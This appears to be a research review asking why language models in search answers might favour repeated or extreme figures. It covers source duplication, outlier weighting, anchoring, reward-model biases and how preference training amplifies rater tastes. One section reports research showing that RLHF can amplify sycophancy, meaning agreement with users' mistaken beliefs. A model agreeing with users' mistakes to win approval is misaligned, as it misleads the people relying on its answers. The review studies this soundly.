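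Copies on the web are usually reworded, but rewording doesn't seem to remove the effect of repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* gave models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. With one or two documents, different pieces of evidence were more persuasive than paraphrases of the same one. As the number of documents grew, the paraphrases became more persuasive.

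Duplicates don't always change the answer, though. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an experiment, CUE-R, in which repeating a retrieved document word for word left the overall accuracy of the answers unchanged. Repetition may matter most when the repeated claim contradicts another source, as in the test by Schuster and colleagues, or the model's initial answer, as in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*

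### When repetition is confirmation

Agreement between sources is useful evidence if they could have made different mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A government body is right 80 per cent of the time, so the odds in favour of its answer are 4 to 1. A social media user is right 60 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If k users independently contradict the government, the odds that the government is right are:

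4 ÷ 1.5ᵏ

If one user disagrees with the government, the odds that the government is right are 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance. The chance falls to 64 per cent with two independent users and 44 per cent with four, at which point a careful reader should side with the users. If the other three only copied the first, the chance stays at 73 per cent, and a model that counts the copies as independent sources would side with the users without good reason.

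Agreement between models is good evidence that a paper exists, because models rarely invent the same false reference. In Naser's study of ten models, references given by only one model matched a real paper 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for those given by three or more. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the paper's findings are right, because the models may have learned about it from the same web pages.

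Counting copies could change the median for the late orders. Suppose thirty pages give a figure of 47 per cent and all link to the same press release. The median of those pages and the other six estimates would be 47 per cent, but with the copies removed it would be 15 per cent.

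## Whether extreme figures win over typical ones

In the original late orders example, only one of the seven estimates is 47 per cent, so repetition among the pages can't explain why a model would choose it. A model might instead choose that estimate because it is so far from the others.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether models favour extreme figures over typical ones. A direct test would give models several real sources with different figures for the same quantity, and record whether they report the extreme figure, the median or a range. The nearest experiments use invented sources, a single document or no documents. They suggest models tend to discount a figure that is merely unusual, but give it much more weight when it comes with a description of how it was measured.

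### One estimate from four sources

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, came closest to running the missing experiment. They wrote chat threads for three invented workplaces, in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They then asked six models for a single best estimate each. In the most useful threads, three sources roughly agreed and the fourth, an analyst, gave a very different figure.

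In one version, the other three put customer retention at 80, 82 and 85 per cent, and the analyst put it at 49. That is about 13 median absolute deviations from the middle of the four, so it is at least as extreme as the 47 per cent for late orders. In the mirror image of this thread, the analyst's figure was far higher than the others. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence like this:

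pull of the outlier = (model's estimate − average of the other three) ÷ (outlier − average of the other three)

A model that ignored the analyst's figure would score 0, and one that adopted it would score 1. A model that averaged all four figures would answer 74 per cent and score 0.25.

When the analyst gave only a number, the outlier had a negligible effect on all six models. They gave it less weight than a plain average would have, so they discounted the extreme figure instead of favouring it.

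The result changed when the analyst described a method. In the retention thread, the method was a model built on 18 months of sales records from 2,400 accounts, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) of 46 to 52 per cent. A third version described the same method but gave an impossibly narrow interval of 48.97 to 49.03 per cent, although a sample of 2,400 leaves a margin of about two points either way. The table shows the pull of the outlier, averaged over the three workplaces.

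| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A pull of 0.72 would lower the retention estimate from about 82 per cent to 58 per cent. Qwen, by contrast, gave the analyst about as much weight as a simple average would.

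Some of this is good judgement. The other sources in the retention thread offered little beyond a number, so a careful reader might also side with the analyst who had 2,400 accounts. But good judgement doesn't explain why impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much pull as valid ones, compared with a description of the method alone. When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95 per cent of the time. In the full thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12 to 29 per cent of cases, and about half the time or more they endorsed the analyst anyway. Sonnet called the interval "unrealistically precise for retention data" and still estimated 52 to 55 per cent.

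When the analyst described a technical procedure that had nothing to do with the question, most models treated the figure much like a bare number. To make a difference, the description had to sound like the right kind of analysis. This fits what Vishwakarma and colleagues found for product reviews, where claims with supporting tests beat bare claims.

A second measure gives a less clear result for bare numbers. Pradhan and Goley calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate, using threads with different patterns of agreement. They write that an analyst who gave only a number had a share of 25 per cent or less, the level they treat as equal weighting, but their table shows shares from 17 to 45 per cent. The 25 per cent benchmark is also slightly off, because the sources' high and low figures were not equally far apart. A model that averaged the four numbers would give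 the analyst a share of 19 per cent in the retention threads, 22 per cent in the advertising threads and 33 per cent in the disease threads. All six models gave the analyst more than 22 per cent in the advertising threads, where the analyst had examined the campaign data and the senior executive was going by instinct.

The experiment also required a single number, whereas a search answer usually isn't limited to one. A model could estimate retention at 80 per cent and still write that "some estimates are as low as 49 per cent". How far an outlier shifts a model's best estimate therefore doesn't show how often the model would quote the outlier, or whether it would put it in the first line.

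### Surprising figures in a single document

Earlier evidence against the claim comes from Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions, first from memory and then with a document that contained the answer. They also made versions of each document with a wrong answer. For drug doses, sports records and news figures, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10. They shifted years by up to a century and replaced names with alternatives ranging from plausible to silly. For example, the tennis player Sandy Gumulya became Sandra Gumulya in one version and Sandy Bubbleyumya in another.

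One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The benchmark's answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory.

| Dose in the document (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 20 |

GPT-4o accepted a dose 50 per cent too high but rejected one ten times too high. Across the benchmark, the further a document's figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. The model was also 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to use the document's answer when the probability of its own answer was 10 points higher, depending on the type of question.

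The models were still quite easy to mislead. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 31 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 61 per cent. Nor did they always reject absurd figures. GPT-4o accepted a speed-skating record ten times longer than the one in the answer key. (The key itself has at least one mistake. It gives 49.45 seconds for 10,000 metres, which would require an average speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour.)

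*ClashEval* measures how far a figure is from the answer the model gives from memory, which may differ from how far it is from the other sources. A model that answers from memory that about 15 per cent of orders arrive late would be less likely to adopt 47 than 18. But if the model had learned the famous 47 per cent in pretraining, the same tendency would favour 47 over 15. A model with no firm answer from memory might accept either figure, and models probably often lack a firm answer when the figures are recent. GPT-4o answered only 9 per cent of the news questions correctly from memory, compared with 97 per cent when it had the right document.

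The olanzapine example also suggests that models are more likely to accept moderate exaggeration than wild exaggeration. A late delivery rate of 47 per cent is high, but not absurd like a 300 mg dose.

Most of these tests used a single document, whereas a search answer draws on several. Wu and colleagues also gave two of the models four additional documents similar to the question. GPT-4o followed the wrong document 38 per cent of the time, down from 58, and Claude Opus 24 per cent, down from 29. But when one of the documents contained the right answer, the extra documents lowered Opus's accuracy from 94 to 84 per cent. The models may have relied less on any one document when there were more to read, so the results don't show that they compared the documents and spotted the outlier.

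### What models guess without any sources

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people would know exactly. Answering from memory, all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This is nearly the opposite of what might be expected from models that favoured extreme numbers.

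The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so that an answer ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. They then fitted a straight line for each model:

typical error = slope × (log₁₀ of the true value − log₁₀ of the crossing point)

The crossing point is the size at which a model's overestimates turn into underestimates. Its median was 10^6.3, or about two million, and the slopes ranged from −0.21 to −0.48. For a true value of 200 million, a hundred times the crossing point, the line predicts an error between −0.42 and −0.96, which means the estimate would be about 2.6 to 9 times too low. For a true value of 20,000, the estimate would be too high by the same factors.

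People show a similar pull towards the middle, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who has little idea whether a city has 50 or 5,000 piano tuners is sensible to guess something in between. In the models, the pull explains a median of only 17 per cent of the variation in typical errors from one question to the next.

The finding is evidence against a general tendency to produce extreme numbers. It is weaker evidence about summaries of search results, because the models had no figures to choose from. The models were also fairly small and answered with their thinking modes switched off.

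Together with *ClashEval*, it even suggests how a model could come to favour inflated figures. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, with true answers from 13 to 382, all 14 models tested guessed too high on average. If a model's own guess is too high, an exaggerated figure in a document may be closer to that guess than the correct figure is, and the model may then be more likely to adopt the exaggerated one. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

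### Anchoring

Anchoring is the main evidence that a number can influence a model just by appearing in its input. In the classic human experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates, although the wheel was unrelated to the question.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models with two kinds of anchor. In the first, the model had to say whether the true answer was higher or lower than some number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated an index:

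anchoring index = | median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor | ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 500 and 2,500 fjords and the median estimates are 1,000 and 1,600, the index is 600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.3. In people it is usually around 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4.

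The second kind of anchor was irrelevant to the question, such as a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. Here a question counted as anchored if the extra sentence changed the answers significantly and by more than 20 per cent on average. The table shows the percentage of questions that met these standards for five of the models.

| Model | Comparison with a number | Irrelevant number | All questions |
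|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 33.3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

The two reasoning models were anchored least often overall, but comparison questions still anchored them about a third of the time. Such anchors are also more relevant to search, where the numbers a model reads are usually about the question.

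These rates probably overstate how common the effect is. Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models were unlikely to know and that would bring out anchoring. Their index uses the absolute difference, so it would also count an estimate that moved away from the anchor. To test irrelevant numbers, they compared a prompt that had an extra sentence with one that didn't, so some of the changes may come from the sentence about the slot machine rather than the number in it.

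Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided that last problem by changing only the number and not the wording. He measured the probability that six small, older models gave to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent, then averaged the answers, weighted by probability, to get each model's expected estimate. A higher anchor usually raised that estimate, though by very different amounts across models. This shows that anchoring can shift the whole range of likely answers and is not just an accident of which one the model happens to produce.

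The measured strength of anchoring depends heavily on the set-up. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this by varying the model, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt introduced it, the question and the treatment of outliers. The 2,430 combinations produced anchoring indices from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring or none, depending on which reasonable set of conditions they chose. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration, not an estimate of how much models anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that the effect also depends on a model's confidence and on its training after pretraining.

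Even strong anchoring would not amount to a preference for extreme figures. A low anchor lowers an estimate just as a high one raises it, so 9 per cent could move the estimate as much as 47 if the model read it first. With an anchoring index of 0.3, an estimate of late orders would be about 11 points higher after 47 than after 9 (0.3 × 38). Extremity matters only because an anchor further from the estimate moves it more. If the effect is proportional to distance, an anchor of 47 would move an estimate of 15 by almost 10 points, and an anchor of 18 would move it by less than one.

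In the experiments, models also had to guess quantities they didn't know. A model given seven estimates has much less need to guess and might treat the first figure as one piece of evidence among several.

### Adding statistics to a page

If models favour numbers, adding them to a page should make it more prominent in their answers. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the "up to 40%" promises, found this when it tested nine ways of rewriting web pages. Adding statistics raised a page's weighted share of the answer from 19.3 to 25.2 per cent, and only adding quotations raised it more.

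In *Think Before Writing*, Liu and Xu (2026) tried the same nine edits on the same benchmark with newer models, and all nine lowered visibility. The table shows the rewritten pages' share of the answer, with text near the top weighted more heavily.

| Model writing the answer | Unedited page (per cent) | Range for the nine edits (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.34 | 10.92–12.21 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 8.89 | 4.62–5.62 |
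| Qwen-plus | 5.20 | 2.75–3.72 |

With Gemini, even the best of the edits cost the page more than a third of its visibility.

The newer result doesn't necessarily overturn the older one. Liu and Xu started with pages written by GPT-4o-mini, which were probably fluent and well organised, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues edited pages from the web. A second round of automatic rewriting could have removed useful details or made the text less natural. Liu and Xu were also comparing the edits with their own method, which would look better by comparison if the edits performed poorly. Their method adjusts 13 features of a page, including the amount of statistics, so they evidently don't regard statistics as useless.

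Together, the two studies suggest that statistics don't reliably help a page, but neither shows whether large numbers do better than ordinary ones. An edit counts as adding a statistic whether it adds "15 per cent of orders arrive late" or "47 per cent". To test whether the size of the number matters, a researcher would have to change the values between versions of the same page while keeping the number of statistics the same.

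### When numbers disagree with words

Sources can also conflict when one gives figures and another gives a description. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, using artificial risk scores between 0 and 1. The model saw a series of 16 scores and a short written summary, which might describe a moderate start and a strong increase, and had to predict whether the next score would be above or below 0.5. The researchers designed the test cases so that the scores and the summary implied opposite predictions and each was right equally often.

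The preference for numbers over text varied by model family. The four Qwen3 models consistently followed the numbers, even when the text was right. Llama and Mistral relied more on the text, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at reading the numbers. Gemma was the most balanced. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were not consistently more or less biased. All the models were small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current search products may behave differently.

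The evidence that came last usually had more influence. Han and colleagues found the opposite with conflicting health pages, where models more often followed the first page. Models also responded more consistently to which evidence was newer than to a warning that some of it was unreliable.

The most interesting result for search answers is that Qwen3 and Gemma often followed a ready-made prediction that added no new evidence. In some prompts, an invented forecasting tool predicted the next reading. The tool was described as using the same observations that the model could see, and the researchers always made its forecast wrong. When the forecast came after the observations, the accuracy of these two models was often close to zero. Llama and Mistral were much less likely to follow it.

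A model that behaves like this might repeat a headline forecast and ignore the table underneath it. If headline forecasts tend to be dramatic, it would favour dramatic figures because someone had already stated them as conclusions. But the experiment can't show that the size of a figure matters, because the written summaries contained no figures and the only possible answers were "high" and "low".

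### Vivid stories and exaggerated abstracts

Some research on summaries suggests that models favour striking content, although the content is mostly words rather than numbers. In a transmission chain, a method from the study of rumours, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on, which shows what survives. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) replaced the people with ChatGPT and used stories from earlier human experiments. Like people, the model was more likely to keep negative details than positive ones, and it also favoured information about threats.

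That fits the way models kept adverse effects in their summaries of clinical trials. But the worst news isn't always the largest number. A late delivery rate of 47 per cent is the same as an on-time rate of 53 per cent. If seven sources reported on-time rates, a model that favoured bad news would choose the lowest, while one that favoured large numbers would choose the highest, 91 per cent. The transmission chains can't separate these preferences, because their stories contained no competing estimates. The chains also tested only one early version of ChatGPT.

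A study of medical abstracts comes closer to testing how models choose between findings. When a treatment fails on its main measure, authors sometimes emphasise a more favourable secondary result, which researchers call "spin". Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models abstracts with and without spin and asked how beneficial the treatments seemed. The models rated the treatments more favourably when the abstracts contained spin, and were more susceptible to it than human experts. They also tended to carry the spin into summaries for the general public.

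This is evidence that emphasis can outweigh results. However, each model read one abstract at a time, so a summary that featured the favourable result repeated the abstract's own emphasis. To show that the model itself favours the extreme figure, a study would need to use a page that gave 47 and 15 equal prominence, or several pages that each featured a different estimate.

### Broader wording and larger numbers

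Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) provide some of the clearest evidence that models overstate research findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing the past tense to the present. "The treatment reduced pain in this group of patients" might become "the treatment reduces pain". The odds of such a generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

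The figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, so overgeneralisation was less than 4.85 times as common in the models' summaries as in the human ones. If 10 per cent of human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 0.54, which correspond to 35 per cent of summaries. That is three and a half times the human rate, still a large difference.

Such a summary makes a claim broader but doesn't necessarily make any number larger. Suppose a survey of 400 shops found that 15 per cent of their orders arrived late last year. A model that writes "15 per cent of online orders arrive late" has extended the finding to all shops and all years, but the figure is unchanged and is the median of the seven estimates. Another model might write that "a courier's records for one city showed that 47 per cent of parcels were late in the week before Christmas". That model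 has chosen the most extreme figure but described it accurately. Counting broad statements would detect only the first error.

The two problems overlap when a summary drops the conditions that made a number unusual. If the model shortens the Christmas finding to "47 per cent of parcels arrive late", a figure that was accurate for one city in one bad week becomes a false claim about parcels in general. The model need not have chosen 47 over another number, since the page may have contained no other figure.

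## Whether the bias comes from pretraining or from preference training

A developer whose model kept picking figures like the 47 per cent would need to know which stage of training to change. If the bias came from pretraining, better instructions for the raters who compare answers won't help, and filtering the pretraining text may achieve little if the bias came from the raters. Nobody seems to have traced a preference for striking figures to either stage. But researchers have worked out how preference training can magnify a slight preference among raters, and they have tested related biases in reward models and in models at different stages of training.

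### How a slight taste among raters can grow

Suppose raters compare two answers about late orders that are equally good, except that one leads with 47 per cent and the other with 15. They choose the striking answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which Song and colleagues also used to rate websites. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

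P(striking answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−reward gap))

A win rate of 55 per cent therefore corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. The size of the penalty is a number called β. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the ideal result of this training is:

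new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the striking answer by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. A model that used to give each answer half the time would now give the striking one 88 per cent of the time (7.4 ÷ 8.4).

The table repeats the calculation for other tastes and other values of β, always from an even split.

| Raters choose the striking answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
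|---|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent of the time | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55 per cent of the time | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60 per cent of the time | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When β is 1, the model ends up with the same split as the raters. With a weaker penalty, it goes well beyond them.

The result also depends on how often the model led with 47 per cent before preference training. If one draft in ten did, training with β = 0.1 would raise the share to 45 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if one in a hundred did. In this calculation, preference training changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, so pretraining matters even when the preference for striking numbers comes entirely from the raters.

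The effect looks cleaner here than it would in practice because we have assumed that the two answers differ in nothing else that affects the reward, that the reward model has learned the raters' taste exactly, and that training reaches its ideal end point. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and developers may stop training early. A β of 0.1 means little unless we know the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

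Raters can also favour most of the striking answers without giving striking answers a higher average reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that when training pressure is weak, the average reward gap determines whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. Suppose half of a model's answers are striking. Nine in ten of these beat a plain answer 55 per cent of the time, but the tenth contains an absurd figure and wins only 5 per cent of the time. If reward gaps are measured as the log-odds of winning, the average gap is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) ÷ 10 = −0.11, so weak training would make striking answers slightly rarer. Stronger training would make them more common. With β = 0.1, where β is the penalty for departing from the original model, the absurd answers would almost disappear and the other striking answers would become 7.4 times as likely relative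 to the plain ones. Striking answers would then rise from half of the total to 87 per cent, an increase that a developer who checked only the average reward would miss.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the model agreed with the mistake more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The reward model's bias therefore predicted whether the model would become more or less sycophantic, which is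 good evidence for the mechanism but doesn't establish that reward models favour large numbers.

### Whether raters have such a taste

No published study seems to have measured how often raters choose an answer because it contains an extreme figure. The closest evidence is about citations, which can also make an answer look well supported at a glance.

The Search Arena coefficients for irrelevant and supporting citations (0.27 and 0.29) are on the Bradley–Terry scale, so they can be converted to vote shares. With everything else equal, a response that scores one unit higher on the study's normalised measure of either kind of citation would get about 57 per cent of votes. A preference as small as the 55 per cent in the calculation is therefore plausible, although one unit of citations is not equivalent to one bold figure.

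Answer length had an even larger coefficient, 0.33, but only 0.16 for simple factual questions. So someone who asks what share of orders arrive late may mind a short answer less than someone who asks for an analysis. That could make them more likely to prefer "up to 47 per cent" to a longer answer that gives the range.

The kind of source cited mattered much less. Citing technology sites, community blogs or social media had coefficients of 0.06 to 0.07, and citing Wikipedia had a coefficient of −0.07. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that voters rejected them because the articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for a question about recent events. Both problems concern relevance, so these voters weren't necessarily reacting to Wikipedia's name.

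The votes are also noisy. Three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knows what they wanted from the question. But users' existing opinions may also affect their votes. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, especially when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as in Search Arena. If they are right, a shop owner who already thinks couriers are hopeless might vote for the answer with the 47 in it.

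Researchers who judged answers to scientific questions had a different taste in citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could look up the cited sources. Both answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved papers. The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, which it measured like this:

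diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of an answer's citations that go to the first source, p₂ the share that go to the second, and so on. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites a single paper four times scores 0.

The researchers preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. Increasing an answer's lead over its rival by one standard deviation made it 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if the lead was in citation diversity, but 3.5 points less likely if it was in the number of citations. The age of the cited papers made no significant difference. The results were in the same direction in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with doctoral training.

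This seems to contradict Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to get more votes, but the two studies measured different things. Search Arena's count doesn't separate new sources from repeated ones. In the analysis by Hou and colleagues, citing a new source raises both the citation count and source diversity, whose effects partly cancel, while citing the same source again raises only the count. The people judging the answers also differed, and researchers who can check the references may be harder to impress with irrelevant ones than members of the public.

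For the late orders, a preference for varied sources would slightly favour the representative answer, because it takes several sources to support "about 15 per cent, with most estimates between 9 and 22" and only one to support "up to 47 per cent".

### What reward models add

A reward model could mistakenly learn to favour striking figures even if raters had no preference for them. Its training data contain thousands of features that correlate with better answers, and the data don't directly identify which of them the raters cared about.

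The clearest relevant bias is against expressions of uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions of knowledge and reasoning, comparing plain answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. All five models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

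Such a reward model might penalise "estimates vary, but most are near 15 per cent" but not "up to 47 per cent". However, the experiment tested only writers' doubts about their own answers. A range such as "9 to 22 per cent" expresses uncertainty in the evidence and can sound authoritative, so the model may not penalise it.

Training with a biased reward model also doesn't always bias the language model. Lamparth and colleagues used one of these five reward models to train a small Llama model, with β set at only 0.02, and the model's stated confidence didn't change. When they added a penalty for long answers, the answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The penalty had apparently pushed the model towards another feature that the reward model favoured. A developer who trains a search model to be brief could run into the same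 problem, and the model could drop caveats as well as padding.

Other results are evidence against a simple preference for precise numbers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones), while trying to keep everything else the same. They showed 100 pairs of answers for each feature to four reward models and to people, with three people judging each pair. On both vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time, and they chose the exaggerated version more often than people did.

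If a reward model scores a vague answer above a specific one, it can't simply be rewarding numbers. A vague answer about late deliveries, for example, might say that they are common, costly and bad for customer loyalty without giving a figure. A preference for answers that sound assured, whether or not they are specific, could explain the results on both hedging and vagueness. If so, any advantage of "up to 47 per cent" would come more from its lack of caveats than from the size of the figure. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither varied the figures.

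Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two contained it, and the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5 per cent of the time when only one had that. The jargon figure is close to the 55 per cent in the calculation above. With β = 0.1, it would turn an even split between answers with and without jargon into 85 per cent with jargon.

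But those people may not have liked jargon itself. An expert's answer tends to be both more technical and more accurate, so raters who cared only about accuracy would still tend to pick answers with more jargon. The controlled pairs, in which little else differed, support this reading. Across the five features in the study, the average correlation between exaggerating a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly disliked these features, while the reward model had learned to give higher scores to answers that had them.

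Developers also increasingly use language models as raters, which may add other biases. Hou and colleagues had four open models, including one trained as a reward model, judge the scientific comparisons. A one-standard-deviation increase in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times the effect on people. The models couldn't open the sources, so they were responding to the appearance of varied evidence. A higher citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with the trained reward model and 2.1 points with Llama, but had no significant effect with the other two.

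### Creating a source preference from scratch

Song and colleagues tested whether DPO can teach a model to treat a site's name as a sign of quality. They invented three pairs of shopping sites, such as Kelto-Varnis and Temnuki-Dalnuki, so that no model could have learned to favour one during pretraining. They then trained three open models with DPO on 5,000 pairs of responses. In every pair, the product chosen in the preferred response met a shopper's requirements better than the one chosen in the other.

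Only the labels on the products changed. In each pair of sites, one was the target, and its name appeared on the better product in 50, 80 or 20 per cent of the training pairs. After training, the models chose between two products that met the requirements equally well, one from each site. The researchers repeated the experiment with Amazon as the target and eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as its rival. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the target, as a range across the models (and, for Amazon, across the three rivals).

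| Target site on the better product | Invented site | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 50 | 53.7–62.7 |
| In 50 per cent of pairs | 49.4–51.0 | 49.7–51.9 |
| In 80 per cent of pairs | 70.1–75.1 | 78.0–82.5 |
| In 20 per cent of pairs | 24.5–28.5 | 17.7–25.3 |

The preferred responses depended only on the requirements, so careful raters with no bias of their own could still produce a biased model.

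However, the models did not magnify the pattern. They chose the invented target in 70 to 75 per cent of cases, slightly less often than the better product had carried that name in training. If the name were the only clue, the calculation with β = 0.1 would suggest a far more lopsided split. Since the requirements explained every preference in the training data, the models probably learned to rely on the name only in part.

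The experiment shows that preference training can create a source bias, but not that it did so in ChatGPT or Gemini. Outsiders don't know how often well-known sites appear in the preferred answers in OpenAI's or Google's training data. The experiment also used a strong pattern, at 80 per cent, and only a choice between two shops, while ordinary preference data cover far more.

The same thing could happen with numbers. If better answers tended to be more detailed, and detailed answers contained more dramatic statistics, a model might learn to treat dramatic statistics as a sign of quality. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with figures in place of site names.

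### What was there before preference training

One of the three models in that experiment, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had been trained on examples of good responses but had not yet had preference training. It already chose Amazon over eBay in 58.0 per cent of cases, over AliExpress in 59.5 per cent and over Etsy in 62.7 per cent, so it can't have needed preference training to favour Amazon.

That still doesn't show that the bias comes from pretraining. The example responses may have favoured Amazon, and some may have come from other models that had been through preference training. The models' widespread agreement about sites like Walmart and Booking.com could come from raters with similar tastes as well as from similar web pages. The popularity of the papers that models cite from memory doesn't show which stage is responsible either, because it was observed in models that had already been through preference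 training.

Comparing a base model with its finished version is more informative. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* made this comparison for anchoring, using 100 estimation questions with nine possible answers each. The prompts mentioned a low or high number on a slot machine, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. A control version replaced the number with a string of Xs. The table shows how far each anchor moved the model's expected answer, as a percentage of the range of options, and the share of questions on which the low anchor lowered it and the high anchor raised it.

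| Model | Low anchor | High anchor | Both as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2 | +13.4 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −14.1 | +20.2 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5 | +4.2 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −6.3 | +2.3 | 58% |

Both base models showed anchoring, so the effect doesn't depend on later training. It is less clear whether later training makes it worse. The gap between the low and high results grew by about 40 per cent in Qwen and only slightly in Llama, but both finished models followed the anchors on fewer questions. Differences in confidence may explain both changes. Owusu and Feldman found earlier that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if they are wrong. A finished model that is more confident in most of its answers might resist the anchor on many questions and shift its answers a lot on the rest.

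The experiment also ranked the connections between each model's components by how much they contributed to anchoring. Among the top 5 per cent, about 65 per cent were the same in the base and finished versions. But the most important connections in one version did not always reproduce the effect in the other. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, its own top connections reproduced 92 per cent of the effect, while those from the finished version reproduced only 29 per cent. Later training seems to have kept many of the connections but changed how the model uses them.

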